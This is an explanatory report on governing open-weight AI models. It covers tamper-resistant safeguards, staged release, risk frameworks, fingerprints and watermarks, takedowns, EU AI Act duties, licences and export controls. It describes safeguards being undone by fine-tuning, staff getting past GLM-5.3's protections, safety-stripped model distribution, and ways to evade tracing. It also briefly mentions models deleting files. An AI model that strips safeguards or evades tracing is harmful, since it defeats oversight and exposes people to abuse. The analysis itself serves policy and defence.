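If the dangerous knowledge is already in the weights, a developer can try to make it hard to use. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing when a dangerous topic comes up. O'Brien and colleagues used it for comparison because it had been the most resistant to tampering in earlier tests.

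Unlike filtering, circuit breaking kept models from answering questions about dangerous biology even when the answer was in the prompt. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on unrelated text. Using both methods together gave the best protection overall, though no model withstood an attack that combined several approaches.

Earlier safeguards of this kind have consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often sooner. Suppose the refrigerator firm's program adjusts the weights after every sixteen examples. One pass through its two thousand reports then takes 125 steps, and three or four passes take several hundred. The firm's reports are much less damaging to a safeguard than data chosen by an attacker, but a safeguard has to survive fine-tuning by ordinary customers as well as by attackers.

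In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still described resistance to tampering as one of the central open technical problems. They report that existing safeguards typically fail when testers try the full range of possible changes to the weights. Methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model have tended to hide it instead, and a tiny amount of unrelated training has been enough to restore it. Some tests also make safeguards look more durable than they are, so a developer can believe in good faith that a safeguard will last when it will not.

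Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. If they are right, a developer can realistically aim only to make removal so expensive and tedious that fewer people manage it. This would help less than it seems, because one skilled person can remove a safeguard and publish the modified model for everyone else.

More ambitious designs remain experimental. Researchers have tried, so far only on a small scale, to train models whose dangerous abilities sit in a separate part that the developer can hold back at release. Others propose encrypting the weights so that a model runs only with authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated this with a leading model.

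A filter that the developer publishes with the weights could prevent some accidents in the chat window on the refrigerator firm's website, but it would not stop an attacker.

### Delaying or limiting the release

A developer that doubts its safeguards has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It can offer the model through an API for a few months, give the weights to selected researchers, or let approved users download them. Each option lets outsiders examine the model while the developer can still change its plans. Sharing weights even with a small group carries some risk, because any member could republish the files.

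Z.ai tried a short version of this in August 2026. It announced GLM-5.3 on the 14th and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. Selected security partners got access in controlled settings, and Axios reported that maintainers of open-source projects could have a GLM model scan their code for bugs. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on the 28th. They came without the permissive MIT licence that Z.ai had used for GLM-5.2 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

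American companies have used longer-lasting restrictions than Z.ai's temporary measures. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Two weeks is long enough for a partner to find flaws and perhaps for a software maker to write fixes, but too short for customers like the refrigerator firm, which can take months to install them. Z.ai also ended the delay on a schedule it had announced before the testing was complete. That put pressure on the company to finish on time, although it could still have postponed the release if the results were bad.

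### The framework Z.ai helped to write

In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. It divides risk management into six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, evaluating the results, reducing the risks, and governing the whole process. Where a step in any stage assumes the developer can still monitor or withdraw the model, the framework replaces it with one that does not.

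The thresholds depend on four considerations. The deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what rules. The threat source is who or what might cause harm, from ordinary users to teams with a developer's resources. Enabling capability is the most that a team with those resources could get out of the weights. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it. A release crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the capability together exceed what society can absorb.

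Tse and colleagues want an open-weight model to count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because its developer cannot control the environment or choose the users after release. They do not say how much lower. They recommend a "holistic judgment" instead of a separate test for each consideration, so two careful reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

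That judgement places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with normal documentation if the model would still be acceptable with its safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, the developer should stage or restrict the release, and in the red zone, suspend it.

Resilience is hard to account for in a decision about open weights because a developer cannot publish them only to the societies that are ready for them. Tse and colleagues accept that a model may be tolerable in one society and not in another. A cautious developer would therefore have to consider the least prepared places the model is likely to reach, which could rule out releases that richer countries would tolerate.

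The framework deliberately excludes loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that people cannot stop, and systemic risks to society as a whole. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes either risk worse than hosting does, and they promise to add them if that changes. This is debatable for loss of control, because a developer could at least shut down its own service if a hosted model began to behave dangerously by itself, whereas nobody could shut down every downloaded copy. The framework does not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies a model and causes harm.

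### Has Z.ai followed its own procedure?

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 before the framework existed, so the company could not have violated it. The releases can still show whether Z.ai already worked in the way the framework describes.

GLM-5.2 does not look like a staged release. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai published the weights on 16 June, three days after launching the model. CAISI finished its tests on 8 July and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help build cyberattacks as an automated agent. By then, the weights had been publicly available to download for three weeks.

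GLM-5.3 came much closer. Tse and colleagues present it as an example of staged release, and write that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their source is a Z.ai post of 14 August, two weeks before the weights were released. The post can show what the company planned, but not whether it completed the evaluations or what it found.

In the model card, Z.ai reported the model's hacking scores and acknowledged that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". But in early September the card contained no safety test results. It also omitted how often the model refused dangerous requests, whether Z.ai had fine-tuned a worst-case version as OpenAI had with gpt-oss, and what result would have led the company to keep the weights private.

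Anthropic's staff later got past GLM-5.3's safeguards easily, which suggests that two weeks of strengthening them had not achieved much. The public evidence indicates that Z.ai followed the timetable of a staged release, but it is much less clear whether it also did the testing that the timetable was meant to allow.

### Dangers that nobody foresaw

All these measures require a developer to predict something about how people will use its model. The more generative the model, the more often such predictions will fail, because a developer cannot test for a use nobody has thought of.

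Filtering demands the most foresight, because the developer has to name the dangerous subjects before training starts and may have to train again to add one later. Circuit breaking happens later but also needs a list of topics to block. Worst-case testing is more flexible, because a tester can look for dangerous abilities without knowing who will use them or how, but the tester still has to choose where to look. OpenAI examined biology and hacking, and acknowledged that gpt-oss might have unintended effects in areas the company had not measured.

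Developers expected most of the harms that researchers have recorded so far, but they were worse at judging the scale. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, so it presumably expected the model to be good at hacking, but it was surprised by how good the model was. A stricter trigger helps with such errors because it allows for a model being more dangerous than it appears in tests.

Precautions can also prevent good uses that nobody foresaw, and those losses are almost impossible to count. Zittrain has not applied his reasoning about explosives and laboratory cultures to training data, but it supports filtering out a narrow set of facts about biological threats more strongly than it supports filtering out knowledge of software flaws, which programmers use for many purposes.

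Staged release depends least on prediction, because the developer can watch what people do. However, the early users are usually a small group of vetted partners, often from the same profession, with an agreed task. They are almost the opposite of the large, varied and uncoordinated audience in Zittrain's definition. Z.ai's security partners were well placed to find out how GLM-5.3 might attack a network, but they were unlikely to discover a use unrelated to security. A public API would reveal more, but not what people would do once they could change the weights.

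## What can be traced or taken down after release?

Tracking a released model can mean finding its derivatives, identifying which model each one came from, or learning who uses them and for what. Anyone can find many of the published derivatives, and software can often identify a published derivative's parent from its weights. Tracking use is much harder, because nobody can normally see who is using a downloaded copy, or for what, unless the user reveals it or somebody notices the results.

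None of this works for a private derivative like the refrigerator firm's, even if the firm were using the model to write fraudulent e-mails.

### Finding derivatives

Researchers mostly look for harmful derivatives by searching model hosts for keywords, as 10a Labs did for language models with their safeguards removed. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosts of image models for *Monet*, using 99 keywords, and had GPT-5 classify the results. They found 23,947 models, published up to May 2026, whose makers advertised a use that at least one host prohibits or restricts.

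That definition is broad. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images, many of them legal in some countries, and 38% were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property. The total also separately counts different versions of a model and copies on different hosts.

A keyword search misses models when their makers hide what the models are for. Wang and colleagues found 66 names in which makers had disguised a sensitive word with symbols or numbers, and they consider their total a lower bound. Keyword searches can also return models made for other purposes. Kamachee and colleagues found over 29,000 models on two hosts by searching for words often associated with abusive images, but cautioned that one such word is not enough to tell what a model is for.

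### Declared parents

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, point out that the parent tags behind Hugging Face's family trees are optional and unverified. They cite an earlier study in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. Some people had presumably trained a model from scratch and had no parent to name, but many others left the information out.

These gaps matter most when somebody discovers a flaw in a popular base model. The developer could use the tags to find and warn the makers of derivatives, but it would miss everyone who left the tag blank. A tag can also be incomplete. The makers of Rio de Janeiro's model, for example, credited Qwen but left out Nex.

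### How a fingerprint works

A derivative's weights contain evidence of which model it came from. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the new model's weights stay close to its parent's. Models trained separately from different random starting points have unrelated weights, even if their layers have the same shape. A fingerprint is a small summary of a model's weights that makes it quick to compare two models.

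Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, works in four steps:

1. For each large grid of weights, it selects 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. The grid's function and layer determine the positions, so the tool reads the same places in any two models of the same shape.
2. It downloads little more than those blocks. For a model with seven billion parameters, this means reading 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, which takes around two minutes.
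3. It compares the sample with stored samples from 37 well-known base models.
4. It combines several measures of similarity into a probability. It reports a match at 90% or above and treats anything from 50% to 90% as inconclusive.

One of the measures is the cosine similarity between two lists of sampled weights, *a* and *b*:

*similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)*

The result is 1 if the lists are identical or proportional, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

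The tool also compares how much the weights vary from layer to layer, some short lists of numbers in full, and the "singular values" of certain grids. Singular values are useful because they do not change if someone reshuffles or rotates a grid to disguise it.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on derivatives whose publishers had documented the parent. The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models in the main test, and it wrongly matched none of 107 unrelated pairs. It assigned true parents a probability of at least 94% and false ones at most 66%. The derivatives included ordinary fine-tuned models, models with extensive further training on code, and one descended from a series of merges.

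Bin Adil and Aamir tested only thirteen models and describe the perfect score as "no errors at this scale". They set aside two harder cases. The tool found no match for a model that its makers had expanded from 32 to 48 layers, and it gave no verdict on a copy compressed in a format it could not unpack.

The method can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merge, much as Nex-AGI did with Rio's model. For one merge of three parents, the maker had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and modelDNA estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1% from the samples alone. But the user has to supply the candidate parents. Nex-AGI had an obvious reason to test its own model, which an outsider might not have thought to include.

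### When fingerprints fail

Other tests show that a fingerprint's reliability depends on what it measures and how someone has changed the model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several fingerprints after fine-tuning, compression, merging and pruning (removing part of a model). After pruning, a cosine comparison of weights could barely link the model to its original, while two newer methods stayed stable.

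*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for tracing a model to its parent using the internal patterns that make it refuse requests. In tests involving 76 derivatives, the method identified parents accurately, and it still worked well after fine-tuning, compression and merging. It was vulnerable to attacks that deliberately break safety training, so it may work worst on models whose safety training has been removed, which a developer might particularly want to trace.

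Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because a model trained on another model's answers shares none of that model's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir also accept that someone could evade their tool with enough retraining. Fingerprints are much better for filling in tags that people forgot than for catching experts who want to hide a model's origin.

Casper and colleagues warn that mapping all the relationships on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. Checking each model against a short list of base models is much easier. At two minutes per model, checking three million would take about 100,000 hours, or roughly six weeks on a hundred machines, if the tool could read them all. The host could then check new uploads as they arrived. This would help a developer find derivatives of a flawed base model, though it would not reveal every generation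 of the family tree.

A host that published the results would need to be careful about accusing people. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied copying, and people argued for days about what the correlation meant until somebody compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to be more likely to miss a relationship than to report a false one, and it shows the usual range for unrelated models beside every score.

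### Watermarks

Someone who has a suspicious message but not the model that generated it can't use a fingerprint, but a watermark might help. In a common design for text, the software uses a secret key to mark some tokens as favoured at each step, then chooses those tokens slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but a program with the key can count the favoured tokens and calculate whether there are too many to be due to chance.

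A company with a hosted model can add the watermark as it selects each token. People who download a model control that step themselves and can leave the watermark out, so the developer has to train the pattern into the weights. Later changes can then weaken it. *MarkTune* (2025) reports how often a detector recognised one such watermark, when set to flag 1% of other text by mistake:

| Change to the model | Watermarked texts detected |
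|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
| Pruning | 83.8% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 75.4% |
| Merging with another model | 58.4% |

Even a 1% false positive rate causes trouble when most texts do not come from the model. Suppose a website checks a million posts, and a merged version of the model wrote 10,000 of them. The detector would catch 5,840 of those and wrongly flag 9,900 others, so about 63% of the flagged posts would be false positives. With a stricter threshold, it would wrongly flag fewer posts but also catch fewer of the model's.

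Watermark developers are making progress. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a watermark that fine-tuning weakens but merging can partly restore. However, *OpenStamp* (2026) notes that after fine-tuning, a watermark can stay strong in general text and still weaken in answers to instructions, which are what most people use these models for. Casper and colleagues found no watermark designed to withstand the normal sequence of fine-tuning, merging and compression.

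Few developers seem to be trying to make their open-weight models traceable. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or other ways of tracing the models in the documentation for sixteen prominent model families, although a developer could use such measures without announcing them. Even a perfect watermark would identify the model that produced a text but not the person who ran it.

### Signs of use

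Researchers usually have to infer how people use downloaded models from what the models produce. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 nonconsensual AI-made sexual images and videos of real people from a 4chan message board over 41 days in early 2026. Of these, 56% showed people who were not celebrities.

A commercial detector attributed about 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, Alibaba's open-weight video model. Cui and colleagues left out partly altered photographs because the detector often misclassified them as real. The figures depend on the detector's accuracy. They suggest that people are misusing Wan, but Alibaba can't learn from them who those people are or which derivative they used.

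10a Labs found that the instructions and other details in published applications were better evidence of how people deploy safety-stripped language models than the models' own pages.

Companies that host open-weight models for others can see more of how the models are used, because they can monitor requests. Wang and colleagues found two such companies offering 3,930 of the harmful image models through APIs. The companies do not disclose how often people use these models, so the original developers learn little from the hosts.

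A provider of a hosted model may also notice one part of a crime, such as requests for help with a fraud, even if the criminals do the rest on their own machines. Other evidence comes from victims, the police and charities like the Internet Watch Foundation. But they often discover the harm without identifying the model used, and Tse and colleagues note that developers cannot attribute particular cases of misuse to a source. Incident reports would help more if they recorded the model's name and where the offender got it, when known.

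### What happened when Civitai removed models

Civitai, the main site for sharing image models, banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes in April 2025 after pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped that content from earning money.

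Civitai's new rules took effect on its own site, but people copied its models elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that on 24 April, the day after the change, a large batch of Civitai's models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. The timing suggests that people were reacting to the change but does not prove it. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

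Civitai still lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site would pause card payments from 23 May, preventing users from buying its currency or starting new memberships. The same month, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* says the company cited payment pressure and new laws, and expected the ban to hamper sexual deepfake production, at least temporarily.

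Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that volunteers organised on Discord to save them and had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face by July. The volunteers gave the models names like "Test model", and a separate website listed what each one really was.

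The reporter found the copies because the researchers had kept a list of the deleted files' hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files have the same hash. Hugging Face could have used such a list to check uploads automatically. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a host would also need fingerprints to catch altered copies.

The two sites also had different rules. Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent, but 404 Media found nothing in its policy that explicitly banned models for depicting real people. A model of a real person that broke Civitai's rules could therefore be acceptable on Hugging Face until somebody used it to make a sexual picture without that person's consent.

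More than a year after the first bans, many deleted models were still available. Wang and colleagues found 997 that Civitai had removed but that people could still reach through the archive site, about 12% of the harmful models listed there. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual models 4chan users shared through an archive had disappeared from their original host at least once.

However, the archive in Wang and colleagues' study mostly links to files stored on other sites. Hugging Face held 3,820 of the files, which came from only 424 accounts, so it could remove them all without searching for thousands of separate uploaders. But it may have trouble noticing them, because it relies heavily on users to report problems, and about 80% of the collections containing these files had a blank or missing description.

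### Removing the three largest redistributors

Safety-stripped language models have a similar weak point. Three redistributors published 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs counted. If a host removed all of those, the average for the 3,471 originals would fall from 2.4 copies to

*8,164 × (1 − 0.52) ÷ 3,471 ≈ 1.1*

A host would have to work much harder to achieve the same effect by targeting the models' makers instead of their redistributors, because the 22 most productive makers account for only 31% of the original models. The largest redistributors also have semi-automated systems. Others could eventually replace these redistributors, but until then fewer models would be available in a form that runs on an ordinary computer.

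A popular model might still have four compressed copies after a host removed five, while an obscure one might lose its only copy. The originals would remain, so anyone with modest skills could compress them again. A host that wanted lasting results would have to remove the originals too and keep checking for new copies.

Closing whole accounts would cause unnecessary damage. Only 364 of the more than 26,000 conversions by the smallest of the three redistributors are of safety-stripped models, and people like the Upper Sorbian teacher might depend on the other conversions. Removing only the safety-stripped copies from the two larger accounts would still reduce the average to about 1.2.

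The second-largest account, with 936 copies, has already disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. Losing that account alone would reduce the average from 2.4 to 2.1. 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but did not measure whether fewer people downloaded or used the models after the account disappeared.

Removing a model from Hugging Face leaves other routes open. Many more applications mention the registry that installs models with one command than mention downloading from Hugging Face, so both would have to remove the model. Neither can delete a copy that somebody already has. Removals therefore mainly affect people who have not yet found a model, especially those who would give up after a short search. They may deter a curious teenager, but probably not an organised criminal group.

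### Zittrain's remedies for dangerous software

In 2006 Zittrain proposed two remedies for a related problem, the unfamiliar programs that PC owners could not judge for themselves.

Zittrain's first remedy was to pool information from other people's computers. He imagined a dashboard showing how many machines ran a program and whether their owners were more or less satisfied than other people. It could also automatically collect facts such as how often those machines restarted or displayed pop-up windows. A cautious person might wait before running a program that was suddenly very popular but that nobody had a week earlier.

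A similar dashboard would help the refrigerator firm choose a model. It could show how a derivative and its parent performed on standard tests, including whether fine-tuning had weakened the safety training. It could also show whether other businesses had seen the model insult customers or delete files it could access.

A user satisfaction score would do nothing to protect a woman whose classmate wants to make sexual pictures of her. He and the model's other users would rate the model highly if it made such pictures well, so the score would help people find the most effective model for abuse.

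His second remedy was a computer that could switch between two modes. The "green" mode would run only approved software and hold the owner's valuable data. The "red" mode would run any software, with its own operating system and data, so an experiment that went wrong would do less damage.

Zittrain saw several problems with this. Internet providers might charge more to connect a red machine, and employers might offer only green ones, which would shrink the audience for new software. Green mode might be so restrictive that nobody wanted it. Someone would also have to decide which programs to approve, and he hoped a public-interest effort could do this without creating a new gatekeeper.

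For models, red mode would mean running an unfamiliar derivative where it could not reach the owner's files, passwords or bank account. This is a sensible precaution for anyone trying out an AI agent, but it does not protect the classmate's victim, because the classmate can still make the picture in red mode and send it to the whole school.

### Protecting people who never use the model

Zittrain has not adapted these remedies to open-weight models. An equivalent that protected third parties would have to collect information from the people a model harms and act where models spread.

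If a victim reported a model built to make sexual images of her and the host confirmed the report, the host could share the file's hash and fingerprint with other hosts, which would look for copies and block new uploads. The victim would then not have to find and report every copy herself. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share hashes and removal notices in this way. Hosts could also test new models for abilities that threaten other people, since some makers hide what their models do.

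A model host could create the equivalent of green and red modes with two levels of access. Anyone could download ordinary models, but a new model of an identifiable person could be used only on the host's machines, with filters on, until someone had confirmed that the person consented. The host would have to run the filters itself. Wang and colleagues found that only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in their collection included a standard safety filter, and eight of those 45 came with instructions for turning it off.

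These measures would not reach private copies or hosts that refused to take part. They would also give participating hosts considerable power, which Zittrain wanted to avoid. A shared list could spread one host's mistake or one government's censorship to all of them.

People already exploit automatic moderation. Wang and colleagues found four developers who had added 107 unrelated, politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of their image models so that sites with strict moderation would delete any copies others uploaded without permission. Before acting on another host's notice, a site would therefore need to check the evidence itself and give the uploader a way to appeal.

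## What can law still require, and of whom?

A model host can remove files only from its own site, and only if it chooses to. A government can impose duties on people who would rather not cooperate, but a duty achieves little if they cannot carry it out. The developer of an open-weight model can test it before release but cannot recall it. After release, the people who modify, host or run the model have more control over it than the developer does, and there are far more of them.

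### The original developer

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for large models on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers) and it can generate language, images or video.

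Uploading the weights to a public site counts as putting the model on the market, even if the download is free. The European Commission (2025) treats the developer who uploads a model as its provider, not the site that stores the files, wherever the developer is based. A developer can avoid being the provider by clearly excluding use in the EU. In that case, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes over the provider's duties.

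Developers of free and open-source models have fewer duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
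| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let people use, modify and share the model, and the developer must not make money from access to it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer breaks this last condition if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects users' personal data in return for access, unless it needs the data strictly for security.

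The licence condition may discourage developers from forbidding dangerous uses. A developer that forbids them, as Google does in its Gemma licence, is restricting use and may therefore lose the exemption, while one that releases a similar model under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions, can keep it.

Systemic risk depends mainly on how much computing went into training. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of training computing is

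*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model that uses 40 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is under the limit. With 50 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10^25, which is over. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so even one with a trillion parameters can stay below the limit.

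The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. GLM-5.3, for example, was much better at building attacks than GLM-5.2, although Z.ai made both from the same base model. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the computing limit if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the limit. The Commission expects developers to estimate how much computing the training will use before the main run begins, so it may hear about an open-weight model months before anyone can download it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude it from the category. That is sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove the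 safeguards.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, so the later deadline does not apply to it.

The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with turnover above €500 million. The Commission's AI Office still prefers to hold technical discussions with the developer first.

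Some of these powers and duties work badly after an open release. The Commission could order Z.ai to restrict its own API or change its next model, but Z.ai could not apply a fix to copies on other people's machines. The duty to prevent theft makes little sense for weights that anyone may download. Incidents are hard to report because the developer may never hear of them. But testing and notification before release work as well for an open-weight model as for a hosted one.

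### The person who modifies the model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) try to avoid giving everyone who fine-tunes a model the same duties as its developer. With those duties, the Upper Sorbian teacher would need legal advice before she could help her pupils. Under the Guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission assumes a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

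Suppose the teacher chooses a model with four billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about

*6 × (4 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^23 operations*

and a third of that is 1.2 × 10^23. She has 5,000 conversations in Upper Sorbian, averaging 1,000 tokens each, and runs through them three times. That makes 15 million tokens, so her fine-tuning takes about

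*6 × (4 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^6) = 3.6 × 10^17 operations*

This is a millionth of the original computing. To reach a third, she would need about 1.7 billion conversations.

The law firm Freshfields explains that if she can't estimate how much computing the developer used, the limit becomes a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model poses systemic risk. Her fine-tuning used less than 1/90,000 of the lower limit.

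A company that crossed the threshold, for example by continuing to train this model on six trillion new tokens, would generally have to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the model it started from already posed systemic risk, it would also have to notify the Commission. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

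The test separates hobbyists from large companies, but not harmless changes from dangerous ones. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models about biological threats with scientific text only about 0.05% as large as the original training data. Removing a model's refusals can take much less computing than that, and merging two models takes almost none. IplanRio could have released its merged model in Europe without coming near the limit.

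The Commission could not solve this by lowering the limit, because a limit low enough to catch the people who remove safeguards would also catch the teacher. Rules based on what a derivative can do, or what its maker advertises it for, would fit the problem better than a measure of computing.

Modifiers can also have duties for other reasons. If the refrigerator firm offered its model to European customers through a chat window, it would be responsible for the chat service as well as for its fine-tuning. Article 50 of the Act, which began to apply to such services in August 2026, would normally require the firm to tell customers that they were talking to an AI system.

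### The person who downloads the model

Developers can also write their own rules. A licence gives people permission to use the weights, and an acceptable-use policy lists uses that the developer forbids. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card and 425 had an explicit licence, but only 106 cited an acceptable-use policy.

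That count left out Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, because their model cards and licences did not mention the usage policy that Alibaba had published elsewhere. A user could read everything that came with a Qwen model without learning that the policy existed.

Three-quarters of the model cards included some safety information, but much of it was vague. If the refrigerator firm reads that a model "may generate harmful content," it still does not know how often this happens, what sort of request causes it, or whether fine-tuning makes it worse. The amount of safety information was almost unrelated to a model's popularity, so a firm could not assume that a widely used model would have better warnings.

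Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card listing a model's ancestors, how its developer trained it to behave, and its safety test results. The card would mainly help people who want to use a model responsibly, but it might also help someone find a model whose safeguards have been removed.

The legal force of these documents is uncertain. Chae and colleagues found that 61% of the models had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT. These licences let anyone use the model for any purpose, so a separate policy forbidding some purposes contradicts them. A court would have to decide which applied, and would often have stronger grounds for choosing the licence.

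Open-source licences rely on copyright, which may not cover model weights. Copying software without permission infringes copyright, so anyone who wants to copy it has to accept the licence's conditions. But copyright normally requires a human author, and an automated process sets a model's weights. Chae and colleagues think weights are unlikely to qualify, though no court has settled the question. Beldiman (2026), in *From Software to Models*, also finds serious doubts about whether copyright can protect trained models, and therefore about whether conventional open-source licences on them are valid.

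Suppose that before Anna can download an image model, the developer makes her accept terms that forbid using it to make sexual images. Anna passes a copy to Ben, who never sees the terms and uses the model to make such images. If the developer has a copyright in the weights, it can argue that Ben is copying them without permission. Without a copyright, it probably has to rely on its contract with Anna, which does not bind Ben. Even a contract with Anna might fail if the developer had only linked to its terms on a web page, because American courts are often reluctant to enforce terms that people have not clearly accepted.

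The developer also has to find out what Anna and Ben did, and Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to detect violations. There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for breaking an open-weight model's acceptable-use policy, and people change the licences on derivatives as though they do not expect to be sued.

Licences can still influence companies that have lawyers, customers and a reputation to protect. Meta's requirement that the largest companies ask permission is relatively easy to enforce, because those companies are few and well known. A policy against fraud is much harder to enforce, because the people it targets are already willing to break the law.

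### Exporters and cloud companies

Governments can also try to control where weights go. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created an export category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but not models with "published" weights. Under US export rules, technology generally counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on redistributing it, so whether a downloadable model qualifies depends on its licence.

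A company might therefore have needed permission to send a powerful model's weights to one foreign customer, but not after it had published them to the whole world. The practical reason is that nobody can contain the weights after publication. The category has little effect at present because the department is not enforcing it, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* noted in the summer of 2026.

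Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint has to be something that stays scarce, which rules out published weights but not unpublished weights, advanced chips or the data centres that rent out those chips. Controls on chips could slow the training of the next open-weight model, but they would not remove current models from the computers that already have them.

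American policy on chips has been inconsistent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), in January 2026 the government reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, while Congress showed growing interest in stopping foreign customers from renting advanced chips through the cloud. An earlier proposal to make American cloud companies report some foreign customers never took effect.

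Cloud companies could be more useful for controlling large models than small ones, because most people who wanted to run a model as large as Ergo would have to rent machines. A government could order cloud companies not to run a particular model. But a cloud company does not normally know what its customers are running, so it would have to inspect their files or activity to enforce the order. That would worry a hospital that had rented a machine to keep patient records private. A criminal could avoid the inspection by running a small model with its safeguards removed on a laptop.

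Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them. That would end open access and do little about misuse inside the United States.

### Reviews, bans and subsidies

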